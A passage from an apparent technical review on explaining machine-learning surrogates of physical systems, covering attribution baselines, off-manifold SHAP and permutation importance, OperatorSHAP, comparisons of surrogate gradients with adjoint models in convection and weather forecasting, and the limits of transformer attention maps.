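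The correlation between entry sizes separated the families more clearly, at 0.86 to 0.99 for matched pairs, excluding the α1β0 rule, and 0.19 to 0.33 for mismatched pairs. A user who picks the wrong reference could therefore conclude that a good surrogate has learned bad physics. Choosing the right family is not always enough, since the α1β0 explanations had a correlation of only 0.68 with input times gradient, compared with 0.95 for the other two LRP rules.

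Discarding the signs of attributions also loses information. Sensitivities were almost uncorrelated with input times gradient and LRP when the signs were kept (−0.08 to 0.02), but the correlation reached 0.35 for absolute values. Published importance maps often show only absolute values, which makes different methods look more alike than they are.

### Good forecasts with poor explanations

The network's explanations differed most from the physical references on the lobes of the butterfly, where its forecasts were best. The system is fairly stable there and easy to forecast. The explanations were closer to the references in the corridor between the lobes, where small differences in the starting state can send the system to either side and the network made larger forecast errors.

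Higgs and colleagues measured this with the ratio of the strongest to the weakest stretching that the equations apply to a small disturbance. For six of the seven methods, explanation error fell as this ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80 against the matched reference. Forecast error rose with the ratio, but more weakly (0.23).

They attribute this to training, which barely penalizes wrong sensitivities in stable regions. Suppose the true sensitivities to two inputs are 0.02 and 0.01, and a network has swapped them. If the first input changes by 1, the forecast is off by only 0.01. With true sensitivities of 4 and 2, the same swap causes an error of 2, which training penalizes much more. Many wrong sets of sensitivities can therefore produce good forecasts on the lobes.

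The score may explain part of the pattern, because it compares the overall direction of the nine numbers. Where one response is much stronger than the rest, a network that has learned it scores well even if it gets the weaker ones wrong. The link to forecast skill is also indirect, through the stretching ratio. Still, the result clearly shows that an R² of 0.9999 does not guarantee physically correct sensitivities everywhere. No one has yet tested whether operational weather models show the same gap, although several teams have compared such models' sensitivities with those from adjoint models.

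### Choosing the baseline

A climate example shows how much the baseline matters outside a three-variable system. *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) trained a network on simulated climates from 1850 to 2100. The network took a map of one year's average temperatures and estimated the global average temperature for that year without natural fluctuations such as El Niño. It predicted 15.4°C for a map from 2022, and the paper explained this one prediction with four baselines.

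| Baseline map | Output at the baseline | Sum of contributions | Where the main contributions lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | 15.4°C | Mostly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Land and mid-latitude oceans |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Most of the globe, especially the Himalayas and eastern Asia |

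With the zero baseline, the attribution map shows why the Earth is not at freezing point, and the warm tropics dominate. With the 1850–1880 baseline, it shows which regions the network used to recognise global warming. The Himalayas are prominent in this map but unimportant with the zero baseline. Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline, so the baseline mattered far more than the method in this case.

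The polar regions contributed little in the 1850–1880 comparison, although they warm strongly. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that large natural swings make polar temperatures an unreliable guide to the global trend. If so, the map is consistent with strong polar warming, because it shows which regions the network used rather than which warmed most.

The meaning of a zero baseline also depends on the units. Input times gradient assigns no contribution to a place at exactly 0°C. If the same network received temperatures in kelvin, with its first layer adjusted to give the same predictions, that place would have a value of 273 and could get a large contribution. Researchers often rescale each input to have an average of zero, which makes the baseline the average state. Higgs and colleagues find this more sensible in many cases, but point out that the system may never reach its average state.

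Using zero as the baseline can change the physics. Darcy flow describes fluid seeping through a porous material such as rock, and the permeability measures how easily the fluid passes. Setting it to zero in part of the rock creates an impermeable block. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) compared attributions for a Darcy surrogate using two baselines, zero permeability and each sample's average permeability. The zero baseline highlighted the cells around the point of interest, where zero permeability can cut off flow to that point. The average baseline spread the contributions over the whole field. The median correlation between the two attribution maps was −0.24.

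Both sets of attributions predicted the surrogate's response to masked inputs well, so this test could not identify the better baseline. The choice has to depend on the physical question. For example, an engineer who wants to know why a new car shape has more drag than last year's could use last year's shape as the baseline, provided the surrogate can represent both.

### Inputs that cannot occur

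SHAP often evaluates a model on impossible inputs. To calculate v(S), the value of a subset S of the features, the usual version keeps the actual values of the features in S and fills in the rest from other cases, without checking that they fit together. In census data, this can produce a person who has never married and is also a husband, an example from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019). In weather data, it could combine the central pressure of a cyclone with the winds of a calm day.

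Researchers call such inputs off-manifold. If physical laws or strong correlations link the inputs, the possible states occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all combinations. A surrogate learns from points on this surface, so training does little to control its output elsewhere.

Permutation importance has the same problem. It shuffles the values of one input across the dataset and measures how much the model's average error increases:

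importance of input j = average error after shuffling j − average error before

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that shuffling an input's values makes the model extrapolate. It proves that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, an input's expected importance depends only on its coefficient and spread. Extrapolation is a problem for flexible models, because their output for an impossible combination of inputs may have little to do with what they learned.

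Integrated gradients can also evaluate the surrogate off the manifold, even when both ends of the path are real states. Halfway along the line from calm air to a cyclone, the winds and pressures are averages of the two states and break gradient-wind balance, so the gradients there describe the surrogate's response to an unbalanced storm.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured the resulting errors in explanations using an artificial test with a known answer. They generated data with 20 inputs that were normally all close to 0 or all close to 1. In 1% of cases, the first five inputs were close to the opposite value from the rest. A model detected these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation would give the largest contributions to those five inputs.

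The usual form of SHAP failed in about a quarter of cases when the data had very little noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. The method mixed values from different cases, which created new outliers that the model reacted to. A version restricted to realistic combinations of values made far fewer mistakes.

Engineering surrogates can have a related fault when an input is categorical, such as engine type. Software often converts the category into several yes-or-no columns, and SHAP may then treat each column as a separate input, as if an aircraft could have two engine types at once or none. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, warn that this corrupts the Shapley values, and they treat each categorical variable as a single input.

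### Remedies and what they hide

The remedy of Frye and colleagues changes how SHAP fills in missing inputs. Write s_S for the known values and r for the rest. The usual version draws r from all the data, while the restricted version draws it only from cases consistent with s_S:

usual: v(S) = E[f(s_S, r)]

restricted: v(S) = E[f(s_S, r) | s_S]

The restricted average is hard to compute because a dataset usually contains few cases that match a given set of values. Frye and colleagues approximate it either by training a generative model to produce realistic values for the missing inputs or by training a network to predict v(S) directly.

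However, the restriction can hide the kind of dependence that users of surrogates want to find. An example is the model wT + (1 − w)C, trained on data in which sea temperature T and carbon dioxide C were always equal. The usual version of SHAP assigns the fraction w of the contribution to T and 1 − w to C, which reveals when a model relies on carbon dioxide alone. In the restricted version, either input determines the other, so each gets half the contribution whatever the value of w, and a model with the correct physics receives the same explanation as one that relies on carbon dioxide alone.

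*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes this trade-off in general terms. The usual version is faithful only to the model. The restricted version is faithful to the data, but it can assign importance to an input the model doesn't use. Frye and colleagues see an advantage in this. They retrained an income model to suppress its dependence on sex, and its predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of people. The usual version then showed no dependence on sex, while the restricted version still showed that the model used information associated with sex.

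For a surrogate, the choice depends on how users will vary its inputs. If they will only supply combinations like those in the training data, the restricted version describes which information matters. If they might change one input without the other, as in a climate experiment, they need the off-manifold response. That response still needs to be confirmed with a direct test, because a nonlinear network may behave erratically off the manifold for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

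Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose three remedies for permutation importance. One rescales every input to a normal distribution, predicts each input from the others, and shuffles only the part the prediction leaves unexplained. They prove that the shuffled points follow the original distribution if the rescaled inputs are jointly normal. Another generates artificial copies of the inputs, called knockoffs, on the same normal scale.

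The third remedy avoids long jumps by dividing an input's range into narrow intervals, moving each data point only to the two edges of its own interval, and comparing the predictions there. In the team's experiments, all three identified the important inputs much better than ordinary shuffling did. But the normality assumption suits smooth correlations better than strict physical limits, and shuffling only the unexplained part measures just the information unique to an input. In the example with T and C, nothing is left unexplained, so both inputs would get an importance of zero.

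A simpler approach is to treat strongly correlated inputs as one. Higgs and colleagues recommend this, along with choosing baselines from realistic states, such as an observed day with a similar large-scale pattern. Replacing a storm's wind and pressure together avoids an impossible combination of the two, but the attribution then can't show which one the surrogate relied on.

Saves and colleagues recommend comparing the explanations of several surrogates, because equally accurate surrogates can rely on quite different relationships. As with ensembles, disagreement between the explanations is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the relationships are right.

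### Attribution for whole fields

Many physical surrogates are neural operators, which can accept an input field on grids of different resolution. SHAP suits them poorly because it treats every grid point as a separate input. A finer grid therefore changes the units that receive credit and increases the computation needed. Even 16 grid points can be combined in 65,536 ways.

Stiller and colleagues developed OperatorSHAP to give explanations that do not depend on the grid. It assigns each location a density φ, and integrating it over a region gives that region's contribution. They prove that, for a smooth surrogate, this density is the continuous counterpart of both Shapley values and integrated gradients. The remaining problem is to calculate it quickly.

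They do this by training a second neural operator as the explainer. Each training step picks an input field, an output location and a random region S. The surrogate runs with the actual values inside S and the baseline elsewhere, which gives the change v(S) from its output at the baseline. The explainer then adjusts its density to reduce

(v(S) − ∫_S φ)²

After training, the explainer produces a map in a single pass. But training takes so much computation that the explainer saves computation overall only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the equation and the method it replaces. It is therefore mainly useful for a surrogate that returns an explanation with every prediction.

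OperatorSHAP was tested on ten equations and two datasets of flow around objects. For shallow-water waves divided into 64 regions, its attribution maps had a median correlation of 0.996 with a much slower reference calculation, compared with 0.729 for integrated gradients. On most of the equations, integrated gradients did about as well as OperatorSHAP. For flow around an aerofoil, OperatorSHAP reached only 0.737, while a standard approximation of SHAP reached 0.977.

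OperatorSHAP has a clearer advantage for yes-or-no outputs, such as whether a prediction crosses a threshold. The gradient of such an output is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients returns an empty map. OperatorSHAP uses only the surrogate's outputs, so it can still find the regions that push the prediction across the threshold.

It does not solve the off-manifold problem, since it also fills masked regions with baseline values regardless of their surroundings. Stiller and colleagues advise using an average as the baseline wherever zero is physically impossible. A single density also cannot represent interactions between regions. On a reaction–diffusion system with 64 regions, none of the methods explained more than about a quarter of the variation in the surrogate's response to masking, which suggests that the regions' effects are not additive.

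For a few equations, the correct density is known exactly and can serve as a physical reference. In advection, a pattern drifts at constant speed β without changing shape, so the value at location x* after time t depends only on the starting value at x* − βt. When Stiller and colleagues explained a Fourier neural operator surrogate of this equation, the attribution map showed a contribution at the correct point, but its largest peak was at x* itself, where the starting value should not affect the answer. They attribute this peak to connections in the surrogate that pass the local input value directly to the output.

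## Comparing a surrogate's sensitivities with those of the physical equations

When a pattern drifts at constant speed, a physicist can write down exactly which starting point each predicted value should depend on. For convection or weather, a program has to calculate the correct sensitivities. An adjoint model, which is derived from the solver, does this by computing how a chosen output of the simulation responds to each input. A surrogate's gradient has the same form, so a user can compare it with the adjoint model's output number by number.

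### How an adjoint model works

A solver advances the state of a system in steps. If the state changes slightly by δx, the next state changes by approximately A δx, where A is the table of the step's derivatives, called the Jacobian. Now choose a single number J that depends on the final state xₙ, such as the average temperature in some region. By the chain rule, its sensitivity to the starting state x₀ is

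∂J/∂x₀ = A₀ᵀ A₁ᵀ … Aₙ₋₁ᵀ ∂J/∂xₙ

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. An adjoint model evaluates this product from right to left, so it starts at the end of the forecast and works back to the beginning.

Two steps of the Lorenz equations show the procedure. Start again from (5, 5, 20) and take the value of y after two steps of 0.01. Its sensitivities to x, y and z after the first step are 0.083, 0.99 and −0.05. Raising the starting x by 1 changes those three intermediate values by 0.9, 0.08 and 0.05, so the sensitivity to the starting x is

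0.9 × 0.083 + 0.08 × 0.99 + 0.05 × (−0.05) ≈ 0.15

The same backward pass gives 0.99 for the starting y and −0.10 for the starting z.

Without an adjoint model, one can estimate a solver's sensitivities by changing one input at a time and rerunning it, which takes one run per input plus one for comparison. ECMWF's physical model has about a billion inputs. With an adjoint model, a forward run and an adjoint run together take about 3.5 times as much computation as a single forecast, however many inputs there are, according to a training lecture by Chrust and Massart, *Tangent Linear and Adjoint Models for Variational Data Assimilation*.

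Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, is the same calculation as the adjoint method. A network is a chain of simple operations, and backpropagation multiplies their transposed derivatives, working back from the output. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights. To get sensitivities, the user fixes the weights and continues the calculation back to the inputs. Standard software does this automatically, but writing an adjoint for a large solver by hand is a major project.

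### Measuring the agreement

The comparison begins with the choice of a forecast quantity J. The user computes its gradient with the adjoint model (g) and with the surrogate (ĝ), from the same starting state and in the same physical units. Two numbers then summarise the agreement:

cosine similarity = ĝ·g / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

relative error = ‖ĝ − g‖ / ‖g‖

Here ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The cosine measures direction and is 1 if the patterns match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they match with every sign reversed. The relative error also measures size. If the adjoint gives (2, 1) and the surrogate gives (4, 2), the cosine is 1, its best value, but the relative error is also 1 because every sensitivity is twice as large as it should be. A surrogate whose sensitivities were all zero would also have a relative error of 1, so a value above 1 means the surrogate's sensitivities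 are further from the adjoint's than zeros would be.

### Four surrogates of convection

Chen and colleagues applied this test to Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which a layer of fluid heated from below and cooled from above forms rising and sinking plumes. They simulated a two-dimensional layer on a grid of 128 by 64 points and trained four surrogates on 50 simulations with the same loss and procedure. Two of these, FNO and AFNO, process the flow as a combination of waves, while the other two, Swin Transformer and IFactFormer-RB, use attention. An automatic tool derived the adjoint from the solver that produced the training data, so the reference and the surrogates described the same system.

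All four surrogates forecast well. On 20 new simulations, their average relative error stayed below about 0.12 for 100 steps, and IFactFormer-RB's stayed below 0.06. The sensitivity test used the average temperature in a small target region after 20 steps.

| Surrogate | Rank by forecast accuracy | Mean cosine similarity | Mean relative error of sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
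| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | about 2 |

Swin Transformer had the second-best forecasts, but its sensitivities were no closer to the adjoint's than those of FNO, which had the least accurate forecasts. In the paper's illustrated example, the adjoint's temperature sensitivities formed a continuous band some distance from the target region, along the edge of a plume that later moved into the target region. Swin Transformer's sensitivities formed separate patches of both signs, too strong near the target and weak along most of the plume's path. The gap between the surrogates persisted for other target regions and longer forecasts.

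A physical check that needs less computation gave only weak evidence of this. Chen and colleagues also compared the models' errors in the Nusselt number, which measures how much heat the convection carries. Swin Transformer's error eventually exceeded AFNO's, although its forecasts of the whole flow were better. But one number for the whole layer does not identify which inputs a forecast depends on.

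A surrogate can forecast accurately and still have wrong sensitivities, because a small error can have a steep slope. Suppose a surrogate's error is a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.01 that repeats every 0.01 units of input. The prediction is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope is off by up to 6.3. Ripples that fine cannot explain the convection results, because the wrong sensitivities also correctly predicted how each surrogate responded to larger changes in its input. Chen and colleagues suspect that the architectures are responsible. For example, Swin Transformer divides the flow into windows, which may fragment its sensitivities. They have not tested this explanation.

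### Wrong sensitivities misjudge uncertainty

If the starting state is uncertain, sensitivities determine how uncertain the forecast is. For small input errors with covariance B (a table of their variances and of how they vary together), the variance of J is approximately

gᵀ B g

If every sensitivity is twice as large as it should be, the estimated standard deviation of the forecast also doubles. If the pattern of sensitivities is wrong, the surrogate will spread uncertainty from the wrong places, and the estimated standard deviation may be too large or too small.

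Chen and colleagues tested this by adding the same disturbances to the starting state of the simulation and of each surrogate. The adjoint predicted the simulation's response well except for the largest disturbances. The surrogates' responses had much larger errors. At every disturbance size, IFactFormer-RB had the smallest errors, followed by AFNO, FNO and Swin Transformer. A user who estimated uncertainty by running Swin Transformer from many slightly different starting states would therefore get a misleading range, even though each forecast is accurate.

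### Cyclone Xynthia: similar patterns

Testing a weather model this way is harder because the surrogate and the adjoint usually come from different systems. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) studied Xynthia, a cyclone that hit Europe in 2010. The study used SFNO, a successor to FourCastNet, to compute how the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay depended on the state of the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. An earlier study had computed the same sensitivities with the adjoint of COAMPS, a physical model from the US Navy.

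The patterns were very similar. In both models, sensitivity to moisture was strongest in a narrow band within an atmospheric river, a long stream of moist air from the tropics. Both also had an S-shaped pattern of sensitivity to the north–south wind west of Portugal. SFNO's peak sensitivities were generally weaker, and its patterns were coarser.

Baño-Medina and colleagues then adjusted SFNO's starting state along these sensitivities, by amounts comparable to ordinary measurement errors. This raised or lowered the kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s² in parts of the region, about as much as in the physical model. When they moved the adjustments to areas of low sensitivity, the forecast hardly changed.

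They also found faults in SFNO. It was sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, and they know of no physical reason for this sensitivity. It relied heavily on geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure surfaces. Changing the starting state altered the storm's pressure less in SFNO than in the physical model. They suggest that the links SFNO learned between variables are not fully consistent.

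Baño-Medina and colleagues call their comparison purely qualitative because the two models have different inputs, grids and starting data. Xynthia was in SFNO's training data, although it made up only 0.01% of the samples. Doyle and Lloveras (2026) later reported, in *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, correlations of at least 0.7 between learned and physical sensitivities over more than 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. This is good evidence that the agreement on Xynthia was not due to chance. However, a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variance unexplained, and the two studies are not fully independent because Doyle worked on both.

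### GraphCast and NeuralGCM: unphysical responses

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024; journal version 2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*. They asked whether learned models could replace physical ones in data assimilation, which combines forecasts with observations to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. They used the adjoint of MPAS-A, a physical weather model, as their reference.

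They first checked that they had computed GraphCast's derivatives correctly. If A is the matrix of these derivatives, (Au)·v must equal u·(Aᵀv) for any two vectors u and v, and the two sides agreed to 15 digits. Any strange sensitivities therefore came from GraphCast rather than from a programming error.

Tian and colleagues then changed the west–east wind at one point in a jet stream and computed the effect six hours later. In both models, a wave spread downstream. But GraphCast also had a strong response at the original point, where MPAS-A had none because the air there had moved downstream. Stiller and colleagues found a similar fault in a surrogate of simple advection and attributed it to connections that pass the local input directly to the output. GraphCast adds its predicted change to the current state, so its fault may have the same cause, but Tian and colleagues did not test this.

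The backward calculation, for the temperature at the same point, gave a similar result. That temperature should depend on earlier conditions upstream. GraphCast's sensitivities to earlier wind extended upstream, with some noise, but its sensitivities to earlier temperature were confined to the point itself. Its sensitivities to humidity were about ten times as strong as in MPAS-A, mostly high in the atmosphere. NeuralGCM, which contains a physical solver, had more realistic upstream patterns, but its sensitivities were noisy in the vertical direction. Tian and colleagues attribute this noise to the model's learned components.

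The humidity result is weaker evidence than it looks because the MPAS-A adjoint leaves out convection, radiation and other processes too small for the grid. Condensing water vapour warms the air, so an adjoint without these processes probably underestimates the effect of humidity. This objection does not apply to the response that stayed in place, because the adjoint does represent how the flow moves air.

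### Why the verdicts differ

The two studies' findings are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Both found realistic upstream patterns in the sensitivities to wind, and doubtful sensitivities high in the atmosphere. Several differences in method could explain why one study found mostly agreement with the physical equations and the other found serious faults.

One possible explanation is the forecast length. The Xynthia forecast took six steps of six hours, while Tian and colleagues examined a single step. If each step wrongly left 30% of a disturbance in place, less than 0.1% would remain after six steps, and growing disturbances would dominate the result. Doyle and Lloveras give an example where GraphCast and the COAMPS adjoint have similar sensitivity patterns over 48 hours. GraphCast was also the model with serious faults at six hours, which suggests that the choice of surrogate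 is not the whole explanation.

The forecast quantity matters too. Baño-Medina and colleagues averaged over about 500 grid points, which cancels noise that differs from point to point, while Tian and colleagues used a single point. Tian and colleagues' adjoint also lacked the moist processes that the COAMPS adjoint includes, and these matter a great deal in a storm like Xynthia. No one has yet varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

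The studies also differ in how accurate the sensitivities must be. A researcher needs only the broad pattern to find out which region a storm forecast depends on. Data assimilation uses the sensitivities to correct the starting state at every point and height, so noise in them directly harms the correction. Penny (2026), in *Data Assimilation in the era of the AI revolution*, cites a test in which every learned model did worse than a physical one when used in an assimilation system, and only a hybrid of physics and learning kept working beyond 30 days.

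Penny blames the use of mean squared error as the training loss. This loss favors predictions that average over possible outcomes, and the averaging also removes small disturbances that might have grown, so he calls the resulting Jacobian "dead". The convection study suggests that this is not the only problem. Its surrogates received the complete state of a deterministic system, so there was little to average over, and Swin Transformer's sensitivities near the target were too strong rather than too weak.

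Vonich and Hakim (2026) provide further evidence in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* that such gradients partly describe the model rather than the atmosphere. In earlier work, they used GraphCast's gradients to adjust its starting states, which reduced its ten-day forecast errors by an average of 86%. When they gave the same adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its average error fell by at most 21%. If the adjustments had only corrected mistakes in the starting states, both models should have benefited about equally.

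### Sensitivities to satellite observations

GraphDOP, an experimental ECMWF model, learns to forecast directly from observations, without a reconstructed atmosphere such as ERA5. In *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) used backpropagation to find which satellite measurements its forecasts depended on. They judged the results by whether they made meteorological sense, and did not compare them with an adjoint.

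One 12-hour forecast was for the temperature on Kerguelen, an island in the southern Indian Ocean. It was most sensitive to measurements west of the island, which fits the prevailing westerly winds. This pattern was faint early in training and clear by the end.

Another was for air pressure in Ireland on 8 November 2022, when the remains of Hurricane Martin arrived. For the 24-hour forecast, the model relied mainly on water-vapour measurements slightly to the west, where the storm was at the time. For the 48- and 72-hour forecasts, the sensitive areas were further west, around several low-pressure systems.

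Laloyaux and colleagues conclude that GraphDOP has learned to use humidity to track storms, but acknowledge that some of their interpretation is speculative. Penny shows that even a linear model can carry a train of waves across the Atlantic, so sensitivity to upstream conditions does not show that a model has learned how storms grow. Such sensitivity does rule out a crude shortcut, such as predicting Ireland's pressure only from measurements over Ireland.

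### El Niño: checks without an adjoint

Many surrogates have no matching adjoint. Chen and colleagues faced this problem with CTEFNet, a network that predicts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The network uses 12 months of data on nine quantities, including sea temperature and wind, to predict a key Pacific region's temperature over the next 24 months. The researchers computed its sensitivities for 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021 and made three checks.

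They first tested whether the sensitivities were stable across events. They kept only the locations where the average sensitivity was statistically significant, and found that leaving out any one of the three strongest events did not change the main patterns. For La Niña, the opposite phase, most of the sensitivities had the opposite sign. These results make it unlikely that the patterns are noise or come from one unusual event. But a model that uses the same shortcut every time would also have stable sensitivities.

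They also changed the sea temperature and wind in three ocean regions, ran CTEFNet again, and compared the change in its prediction with the change expected from the gradient:

J(X + δX) − J(X) ≈ S·δX

where X is the input, δX the change and S the gradient. The two sides agreed closely, which means the gradient is useful for realistic changes and not just for tiny ones. However, both sides come from CTEFNet, so the agreement shows only that the gradient describes the network. Chen and colleagues' own convection experiment makes this clear. All four surrogates passed the same check, including the two whose sensitivities had a cosine similarity of only 0.3 with the adjoint's. Similarly, a climate emulator that wrongly relied on carbon dioxide instead of sea temperature would pass, because its gradient would correctly predict its own wrong response.

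The remaining check compared the sensitivities with established mechanisms. About nine months before an event, CTEFNet's prediction became sensitive to warmth in the eastern tropical Pacific and to westerly wind. Warm water there weakens the trade winds, which lets more warm water flow east. The prediction also rose when the tropical North Atlantic, which is known to influence Pacific winds, was cooler.

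This is the only one of the three checks that uses outside physical knowledge, but it is not decisive. CTEFNet learned from simulations by 18 climate models, in which many ocean regions warm and cool together, so a sensitivity that matches a known mechanism may still reflect only a correlation. An expert may also find an explanation for almost any pattern. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with known dynamics, not as direct validation.

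### Bringing in outside evidence

Researchers can also test a sensitivity by altering the forecast as it runs. Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025), in *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, repeatedly replaced parts of their model's forecast with the real weather from ERA5 and measured whether the forecast improved elsewhere. Correcting the tropics barely improved forecasts for the middle latitudes, and the gradients also showed little tropical influence there. Both results could share the model's errors, because the model still determines how the effects of the corrections spread.

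If a solver exists but has no adjoint, a more independent test is to run the solver with and without a particular change in the input. The two runs show whether the surrogate responds correctly to that change, though not to others. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather* (2026) used the learned model FuXi to search for the small changes that most disturb a five-day forecast of a tropical cyclone. The changes grew in much the same way in WRF, a physical weather model, which supports FuXi's response to them. This comparison does not require the changes to be tiny.

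### The limits of the comparison

A gradient describes the response to small changes around one state. In the Lorenz system, Chrust and Massart find that the linear approximation works over 5 steps for every size of change they tried. Over 50 steps, it works only for changes below about a thousandth of the original disturbance, and over 500 steps, it fails. Adjoints of weather models are therefore mostly useful for forecasts of up to a few days.

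Baño-Medina and colleagues suggest that backpropagation avoids this restriction because it does not assume that disturbances grow linearly. Backpropagation does not need a separate, simplified program, but it still returns a derivative at one state. Doyle and Lloveras address this by using the gradient to change the starting state in small steps, recomputing the gradient after each step. They regard GraphCast's sensitivities as valid for ten days or more, but adjoints cannot be used to check them over that period.

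The reference is also a model, and it is often simpler than the solver it comes from. Convection and cloud formation switch on and off abruptly, which makes them hard to differentiate, so ECMWF uses smoothed versions in its adjoint. *WRF-JAX v1.1.28* (2026) reports that the traditional adjoint of WRF covers only some simplified processes, and presents a version of WRF that can be differentiated with its full physics. Such models should give better references, but they will still have the errors of the physical model, so a surrogate trained on observations could be right when it disagrees with an adjoint.

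A surrogate whose sensitivities poorly match those of the physical equations does not always need correcting. *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?* (2026) retrained surrogates of one-dimensional systems using derivatives from the solver. The retraining removed most of the excess error growth in surrogates that amplified errors much more than the real system does, but it worsened the forecasts of surrogates that already amplified errors by about the right amount.

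Most published comparisons evaluate a model as a whole on a few storms or a set of test cases, and do not check each prediction as the surrogate makes it. An average can hide exceptions, and even IFactFormer-RB, the best of the convection surrogates, had much worse sensitivities than usual in one of 20 test simulations. To check every prediction, a user would have to run the solver and its adjoint each time, which takes more computation than the simulation the surrogate was meant to replace. This check might still not identify the inaccurate predictions, because Higgs and colleagues found that sensitivities can be furthest from the physics where the forecasts are best.

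## Attention maps and internal features as evidence of physical reasoning

Attention weights are much easier to obtain than a physical reference, because a transformer computes them for every prediction. With a surrogate such as GIST or AIFS, a user can plot the weights to see, for example, whether the model gives weight to moist air upwind when it forecasts rainfall. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether such plots explain predictions at all, even when they look convincingly physical.

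Some papers also call any heatmap over the inputs "attention", including heatmaps computed from gradients. Gradient heatmaps are attributions, and they can be computed for networks without attention layers.

### How a transformer computes attention weights

A transformer splits its input into tokens. In a weather surrogate, a token can be a patch of the map, described by a list of numbers. From each token, an attention layer computes three new lists: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer compares that token's query q with the key kᵢ of every token, including its own:

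aᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d

αᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

o = Σᵢ αᵢ uᵢ

Here d is the length of the query, αᵢ is the attention weight on token i, uᵢ is that token's value and o is the output. The weights are positive and add up to 1.

An attention layer might, for example, update patch A using patches A, B and C. The query for A is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys for A, B and C are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0). Their dot products with the query are 4, 2 and 0, and dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.09 for C. An attention map for patch A would show A brightly, B faintly and C hardly at all. A layer usually runs several such calculations in parallel, called heads, and each head has its own map.

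### What the weights leave out

The output depends on the value vectors as well as the weights. If the value vectors of patches A and B have length 1 and that of patch C has length 10, their contributions have lengths of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.90. Patch C then contributes most, although it is the faintest on the map. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that tokens with low weights can have very long value vectors.

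An input can also receive a large attention weight but contribute little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this in the language model BERT, which puts large weights on a marker that separates passages of text. The vectors that this marker passes on tend to be short where its weights are large (the rank correlation is −0.69), so the marker contributes little. Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it applies to corrects the map for this.

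The corrected map still has no plus or minus signs, so it cannot show whether moist air raised or lowered the predicted rain. It may not distinguish between outputs either. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that a common way of combining attention across layers produces the same map whichever answer the network gives. Similarly, if a surrogate predicts temperature, wind and rain from the same final token, all three share one map.

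Information can also bypass attention. Each layer adds its output to the token's previous contents through a residual connection, so some of the old information remains whatever the attention weights are. A feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. Direct local connections are a suspected cause of the misplaced responses in GraphCast and the advection surrogate. In a transformer, a similar fault could be invisible in a map of raw attention weights.

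### Combining the layers

In the later layers, each token already contains information from many others. A weight on patch B in the tenth layer is therefore not a weight on the original input at B. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a correction called attention rollout. It averages the heads in each layer into a table W, adds the identity table I to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the tables of all L layers:

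A = 0.5W + 0.5I

rollout = A_L … A₂ A₁

Suppose the weights for patch A in the example come from the second of two layers. Including the residual connection changes them to 0.83 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.05 for C. Suppose also that in the first layer, A and C each attended only to itself, and B attended only to C. With the residual connection, half of B's content after that layer comes from C, so rollout assigns 0.83 to A, 0.06 to B and 0.11 to C. Rollout therefore ranks C above B, whereas the raw weights ranked B well above C.

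Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that read the start of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. As a reference, they blanked out one word at a time and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, these effects had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. Rollout barely improved on raw attention in a larger language model that classified the sentiment of sentences. With gradients as the reference, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

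Rollout assumes that the residual connection always carries exactly half of the information, and it ignores the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of the exchange of information through attention, not of how the network's internal state evolves.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

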